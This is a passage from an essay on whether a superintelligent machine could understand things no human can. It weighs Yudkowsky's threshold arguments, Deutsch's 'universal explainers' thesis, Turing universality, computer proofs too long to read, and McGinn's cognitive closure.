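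Two rough natural tests suggest that human intelligence requires both culture and a brain that can absorb it. Chollet points out that children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence, and often can't learn to speak later. Such children have also suffered severe neglect, so they are poor evidence of what a healthy brain could do alone. In Herrmann's study, people had fed and cared for the apes for years, but the chimpanzees still solved only a tenth of the problems that required copying a demonstration.

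Social learning may in turn improve individual ability. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Under the same zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This is consistent with the idea that species with more chances to learn from others evolve to be better learners in general. But comparing only two species can't establish that idea, since they may differ for many other reasons.

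If brains and culture depend on each other, nobody can say how much each contributes to the human advantage. Suppose, using invented figures, that a species' power is its brain size multiplied by its stock of knowledge, and that humans have brains three times as large as chimpanzees' and a thousand times as much knowledge. On a logarithmic scale, brain size contributes only 14% of the 3,000-fold difference. But if knowledge could start accumulating only after the brain had tripled, the whole difference depends on the brain. The human record fits both descriptions.

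### Whether machines could take a comparable step

A machine that can copy skills directly might gain from sharing knowledge as humans gained from speech. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of Einsteins who could read one another's minds and duplicate themselves at will. He suggests that humans, by comparison, may be only 1% of the way past the threshold of sharing knowledge.

A simple model shows why this could matter. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. The total then settles at

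1 / (1 − *r*).

With *r* = 0.5 the total is 2 units, with 0.9 it is 10, and with 0.99 it is 100. If nothing is lost, the total grows without limit. The last few percent of copying accuracy therefore raise the total more than all the rest, and there is no sharp line between species that accumulate knowledge and species that don't.

The model favours machines less than it first appears to. Libraries already preserve most of what people write down, so human progress now depends less on *r* than on how much one person can learn, and training an expert takes 20 to 30 years. Machines could avoid that delay by copying an expert. This would be a large gain, but it is unclear whether it would compare with the invention of language.

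Yudkowsky himself raises the counter-argument that starting to accumulate knowledge at all might multiply a civilisation's achievements more than any later improvement in accumulating it. A thousand people who share a little knowledge might outdo a hundred million who share none, but even perfect sharing might not let a thousand outdo a hundred million who share a little. He answers with the printing press, which he thinks brought larger gains than writing had, even though it only improved communication among people who could already write. The example is suggestive, but the industrial revolution came some three centuries after the press, and historians propose many other causes for it.

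He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online, led by four strong players. In his view, the game shows how poorly human brains combine when they can only exchange words. It is better evidence of room for improvement than of how much machines would gain, because chess rewards one consistent plan and involves little work that a crowd can divide.

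AlphaGo Zero is more directly relevant to culture. Go players had built up their knowledge over many generations, and no human could have reinvented it alone and then beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero did so in three days, without studying a single human game. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same for science. One reason to doubt this is that Go can be played inside a computer, where every game yields a clear result almost at once. Much of human knowledge came from trying things in the world, and a machine would have to wait for those results as people do.

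### What one case can show

Yudkowsky himself complains that the most impressive returns on intelligence all come from a single species. That case can still refute some general claims, such as the claim that large gains in ability always require enormous amounts of extra hardware, because human intelligence evolved without a hundredfold increase in brain size. John von Neumann, reputedly one of the most brilliant people of the twentieth century, didn't need a brain twice the normal size either.

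The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is a single case, so it can't show how intelligence scales with brain size. Brain size, wiring, language and population all changed between the common ancestor and modern humans, and nobody can rerun history with one of them held constant. The record is consistent with intelligence rising steadily as brains grew, but also with a jump when our ancestors crossed a threshold. If the rise was steady, a machine with three times our capacity might stand to us roughly as we stand to chimpanzees. If there was a threshold, the extra capacity might bring only modest gains until the machine reached another one, if another exists.

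Yudkowsky expects further thresholds. Humans can't rewrite their own mental code, move onto larger hardware or carry out billions of steps without an error, and he finds it implausible that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold. These are good reasons to think that machines will have abilities we lack, but they don't show that any of those abilities will matter as much as language did.

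The human case is also a biased sample, because only a species that had crossed such a threshold could ask the question. Even if larger brains had made very little difference in most lineages, the species asking would belong to one where they had made a great deal of difference.

The next step could also be less abrupt because AI development differs from evolution. Natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for building technology, so their brains could come close to ours in many respects and still produce almost none. Developers train their systems on human writing from the start and test them for useful work at every stage. A machine with a chimpanzee's general ability might therefore do a good deal of work that people would pay for, and the gap between it and a human-level machine would be much smaller than the gap between chimpanzees and us.

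## Whether a machine could understand what no human can

A machine could be far more able than people even if a person, given enough time, could follow all of its thoughts. Urban's staircase implies the stronger claim that a superintelligence would understand things no human ever could. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has similarly speculated, when discussing life elsewhere in the universe, that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees.

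The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that a machine could understand something no human can. He claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in passages quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that people are "universal explainers" who can explain anything that can be explained. If he is right, a thinking machine could differ from a person only in speed and memory.

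### Deutsch's argument

Interviewed by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, he divides the argument into one part about hardware and one about software. With the book's account of AI added, it runs as follows:

1. A brain, like a computer, can run any program that fits into its memory and finishes in the time available.
2. Its only hardware limits are therefore speed and memory. People can add both, because any technology that made a machine think faster could also speed up human thought.
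3. Suppose that some idea, or a feeling such as love, required a special part of the brain. That part would still work by exchanging signals and chemicals with its neighbours, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could replace it.
4. The rest is software. Humans already have a program that can create new explanations, and Deutsch guesses that any true AI would have one too, which would make it a person.

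The fourth step is the most tentative. Deutsch concedes in the book that there could be several levels of universality, but he knows of no plausible argument for them.

He also argues that a realm only superhumans could explain would be as arbitrary as the gods of Greek myth, so believing in one amounts to an appeal to the supernatural. But quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, and it isn't supernatural. His argument holds only if humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't and there are no more thresholds above it, which he assumes without showing.

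### Running a program and understanding it

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that one simple machine can imitate every other machine of its kind. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, moves along the tape and changes its internal state. If the tape holds a description of another machine, Turing's machine can carry out that machine's steps one by one. With unlimited time and storage, it can run any program.

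Almost every computer chip is universal in Turing's sense, apart from its limited memory. Even an Intel 286 could simulate a human brain, given the right program and enough storage and time. But a 286 running a spreadsheet understands nothing, and an ant can't learn quantum theory even if its brain is also universal in this sense. Turing's result is about which programs a device can run, while Deutsch's claim is about what one particular program, the human mind, can do.

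Deutsch argues for the software claim separately, but it lacks the kind of support that the hardware claim has. Turing could prove his theorem because he had defined exactly what a program is, whereas nobody has defined what an explanation is well enough to prove that one mind can reach every explanation.

A comment under *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* illustrates the difference with the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. Its first few rows are

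*A*(1, *n*) = *n* + 2, *A*(2, *n*) = 2*n* + 3, *A*(3, *n*) = 2<sup>*n*+3</sup> − 3.

*A*(3, 5) is only 253, but *A*(4, 2) has 19,729 digits, and *A*(5, 5) has too many to write out in the visible universe. The commenter could in principle calculate *A*(5, 5) with an infinite notebook and infinite time, but would not understand the result any better. On this view, a person understands something only if they can fit it into a picture of the world and reason further with it.

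The philosopher John Searle made a related point by imagining someone who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. If the rule book described a superintelligence, the person could work through it by hand, but at one operation a minute, matching even one second of human brain activity would take 1.9 billion years by Carlsmith's central estimate. The person would produce pages of correct figures but might not have understood any of the superintelligence's thoughts. The person and the rule book together might understand, as some of Searle's critics say, but that would not make the person a universal explainer.

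### Pencil and paper

Deutsch answers that people have been getting round the limits of human memory for centuries. He quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Few people can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, because it involves 64 products of single digits. Anyone using paper needs to think about only two digits and a carry at a time.

This works well for any task that divides into small steps, but it is less clear whether it works for understanding. Another comment on Deutsch's argument suggests that Einstein's pencil helped because the important results ended up back in his head, where he could reason with them.

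Some computer proofs are too long for anyone to read. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5. In 2016 three computer scientists used a computer to prove that if every whole number from 1 to 7,825 is coloured red or blue, at least one triple will be all one colour. The computer also found a colouring that avoids this up to 7,824. The proof took up 200 terabytes. Someone who read 25 characters a second, eight hours a day for 60 years, would get through about 16 gigabytes, so reading the whole proof would take about 13,000 lifetimes.

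Each step of the proof is easy to check, and a program that people understand can check them all, so mathematicians have good reason to believe the result. But checking the proof doesn't show them why the limit is 7,825 rather than 7,000 or 9,000, and even a person who lived long enough to read every line might not know why.

A mind with a much larger memory could hold the whole proof at once. It might then see a reason that people have missed, or there might be no reason to find. Most long strings of data have no description that is much shorter. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2<sup>*n*−10</sup> descriptions that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much. A truth with no reason behind it would not contradict Deutsch, who claims only that people can explain whatever has an explanation.

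The hard case for him is a truth whose shortest explanation runs to a billion pages, none of which makes sense without the others. A person could check that explanation with a pencil, but only a large enough mind could understand it.

Large groups can understand more than individuals. In an email debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Damien Sullivan remarked that reportedly no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He concluded that companies are already superintelligences that make things too big for one mind to grasp. Engineers can share out the understanding of an aircraft because they design it in sections that affect one another in only a few known ways. But natural systems need not divide up like this, and neither does a machine's design.

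Deutsch can answer that people should then enlarge their own memories. Patel doubts this would be easy. Even if it were, the enlarged person might be unable to explain anything to the rest of us. One commenter on Deutsch's argument accepts that a gradually improved brain might come to understand anything, but says that explaining its discoveries to an ordinary person would be like explaining the role of group theory in semiconductor physics to a kindergartner. The child could learn to manipulate the symbols but would have no idea what they were for.

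Counting future improvements also makes it harder to distinguish humans from other animals. Deutsch tells Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a full human intellect. If we count what a creature could understand after such changes, chimpanzees have no limits either. Deutsch can reply that the ape would need a new program while a human would need only more speed and memory, but this again depends on the unproven claim about software.

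### Where universality would begin

Anyone who claims that people are universal explainers should be able to say which people. Patel cites a literacy survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether adults at that level could explain quantum computing.

Deutsch excludes people with serious brain damage. He thinks a quarter of the population is far too many people to have defective hardware, so he attributes their difficulty to software, meaning what they have learned and are willing to learn. He compares them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin and could learn it, but will never want it enough to do the work.

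Patel objects that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch replies that some unknown factor might explain this, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, if that treatment depended on the child's appearance. This is possible, but he has no evidence for it, and his theory doesn't need it. He could accept that people inherit different thinking speeds and memory capacities, and still hold that all of them would eventually reach the same understanding.

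The same problem came up in a long exchange on an online forum. One participant argued that humans are universal learners and that no further jump is possible, so it makes no sense to compare a superintelligence's view of us with our view of ants. A critic asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could understand any idea, given enough time, and then asked the same about 80 and 90. If there is a sharp threshold for universality, people just below it could never understand some ideas that people just above it could. If there isn't, universality comes in degrees, and a machine could have more of it than any human.

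Defenders answered that a broken laptop doesn't show that computers aren't universal. One added that the threshold should lie close to the human range, because if it were much lower, another species would have crossed it and started building up knowledge before us. This reasonably explains why some people might fall below the threshold. But it also implies that humans are among the least able minds above it, and it gives no reason to think there are no higher thresholds.

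Humans can build rockets, which chimpanzees never will, but when challenged, nobody could name a useful thing that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation never could. This was the best evidence offered against a similar gap between humans and machines. A critic asked what people would observe if there were ideas they couldn't grasp. The failure to name an example is weak evidence, because a chimpanzee could not have listed rockets among the things it was missing.

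The author replied that human language is universal, so people should at least be able to describe a problem that they can't solve. Another participant compared language to ordinary numerals without a decimal point or fraction bar, which seem universal because they can express any whole number, but can't express a half.

Several participants thought the question hardly mattered. A medieval lord facing someone who could make gunpowder would have had no idea what was happening, although both had the same kind of brain. One participant imagined cutting a mind's error rate per step from 5% to 0.000001%. If errors are independent, the longest plan with a 50% chance of success would grow from about 14 steps to about 69 million. No person could carry out such a plan, even if each step were simple enough for a child.

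The author came to accept that a machine able to pursue many lines of thought at once might solve in a reasonable time a problem that would take human scientists centuries. He still considered this gap smaller than the one between humans and chimpanzees, because people would eventually solve the problem too. This argument assumes that people would have centuries to work on it.

### Understanding minds from the outside

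People might understand a superintelligence in general terms even if they couldn't follow its thoughts. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues that computer science, psychology and neuroscience already provide concepts for describing a "zoo of possible minds", each with its own strengths and weaknesses. He thinks that, with some effort, people could work out when someone might build each kind and which kinds would outcompete the others. Predicting all the details would be very hard, he admits, but he thinks enough people with enough time can understand just about anything important.

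In a passage quoted by Vinding, Hanson adds that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because goldfish cannot think abstractly. Humans can, so the comparison doesn't apply to humans and a superintelligence.

Vinding also quotes the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, who uses the Matrioshka brain as his test case. Naam says he can calculate how much computing such a machine could do over its star's lifetime, and how long the speed of light would delay messages between several of them. He expects patterns of information within the machine to compete because its resources are finite, and evolutionary theory suggests some would become parasites and others partners.

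The physical part of Naam's case is sound. Wright could calculate how many bits a shell around the Sun could erase without knowing what it would compute. The economic part depends on more assumptions, since a single mind that controlled all the resources would have no internal competitors. Neither part lets us predict the machine's goals or its next action. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess engine knows that it will obey the rules and win, but that doesn't help the beginner choose a move.

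In an email debate with colleagues, Hal Finney suggests that even insects can predict people to some extent. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom try to catch them. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people without understanding anything about them. Finney concludes that humans might likewise predict simple aspects of a superintelligence's behaviour while understanding almost nothing about its thoughts.

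This supports Hanson less than it seems to. An insect's rules work because people have behaved much the same way for thousands of generations, and the rules fail when people do something new, such as inventing insecticide. Humans can reason about situations they haven't met before, but only with the concepts they have. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer worries that those concepts may be too limited to guide a far more capable AI. He imagines ants that had shaped humans to help with the tasks ants care about, such as building bridges and defending the nest. Those humans would have served the ants well but never discovered science.

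By the time of the debate, Hanson and the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge no longer disagreed much. Vinge had sometimes called the world after superintelligence "unknowable", but his considered claim was that its progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object to that and granted that future minds might think in radically different ways from us.

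### Questions people can ask but not answer

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans may never be able to understand some truths. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys' minds are closed to many things that humans understand. Human minds are also products of biology, "more or less suited to certain cognitive tasks", so they may be closed to other things.

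McGinn's main example is whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. People can observe their own experiences by introspection and brains with their senses, but he argues that neither method reveals the property that connects the two, and he sees no third way to reach it.

Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys don't understand the questions whose answers are beyond them, whereas people do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. He asks readers to imagine a library that contains every possible book of a certain length. One of those books must be the best account of consciousness possible in under 500 pages of short English sentences. If people can understand each sentence, Dennett asks, why couldn't they understand the book? The philosopher Uriah Kriegel goes further and holds that understanding a question is understanding its possible answers.

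Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, defends McGinn by distinguishing two kinds of closure. In the linguistic kind, a creature can't grasp a property because it can't understand questions about it. In the non-linguistic kind, the creature's other abilities fall short, regardless of whether it understands such questions. Dennett's objection could show at most that humans escape linguistic closure. If animals also have non-linguistic limits, humans might share those.

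Demircioglu adds that a person can understand a question while knowing very little about its subject. Someone can ask what physicists mean by "space–time", for example, without grasping the concept. This is a good reply to Kriegel, because it shows that understanding a question can fall far short of understanding its answer. But Demircioglu claims only that closure is a plausible possibility, much as the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth in some respects.

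Dennett's library is certain to contain the best account of consciousness that fits in fewer than 500 pages, but that account might not be any good. If explaining consciousness takes a billion pages, or concepts that English can't express, no book in the library could explain it.

Deutsch's objection to closure is that anyone who claims something can't be understood needs to explain why. Mathematicians have such an explanation for undecidable propositions, in the form of a proof. If a law of physics contained a function that nobody could calculate, people couldn't make some predictions, but they could still understand the function's properties. Rees offers no such explanation, so the objection applies to him. It applies much less to McGinn, who gives reasons why introspection and the senses would fall short, whether or not he is right that nothing else could succeed.

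### In principle and in time

Deutsch and McGinn disagree about what people could understand with unlimited time and memory, as do the participants in the online exchange who argue over whether universality has a threshold. Hanson's claim is also about this question if "enough time" has no limit. But whether people can follow a particular machine, check its work or learn what it has discovered depends on how long that takes and how long they have.

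Finding an answer can be far harder than understanding it, as Dennett's imaginary library of every possible book shows. A person could read the right volume in a week or two. But if each book has a million characters drawn from a set of 30, the library contains about 10<sup>1,477,000</sup> books, more than any physically possible machine could search. A superintelligence would need a better way to find the right book than checking them all. If it had such a method, it could give people an answer that they understood perfectly but would never have found themselves.

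Speed alone could make a machine's work hard for people to follow. If a mind running at ten thousand times human speed spent three days on a problem, a person might need a lifetime to retrace the work, even if they could understand every idea in it. A good teacher could shorten that time a great deal, as textbooks do for discoveries that took centuries.

People might also be closed to some truths that would give a machine no practical advantage. McGinn's missing link between brain and mind could be one, since understanding it would not necessarily make someone better at designing engines or winning wars.

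Deutsch tells Patel that no experiment could refute his view, because it is a philosophical theory. But suppose a machine made a discovery that experiments could confirm, and wrote an explanation short enough to read in a week. If the best experts still couldn't understand it after the machine had patiently taught them for years, that would count heavily against his view, because lack of time or memory would not convincingly explain their failure.
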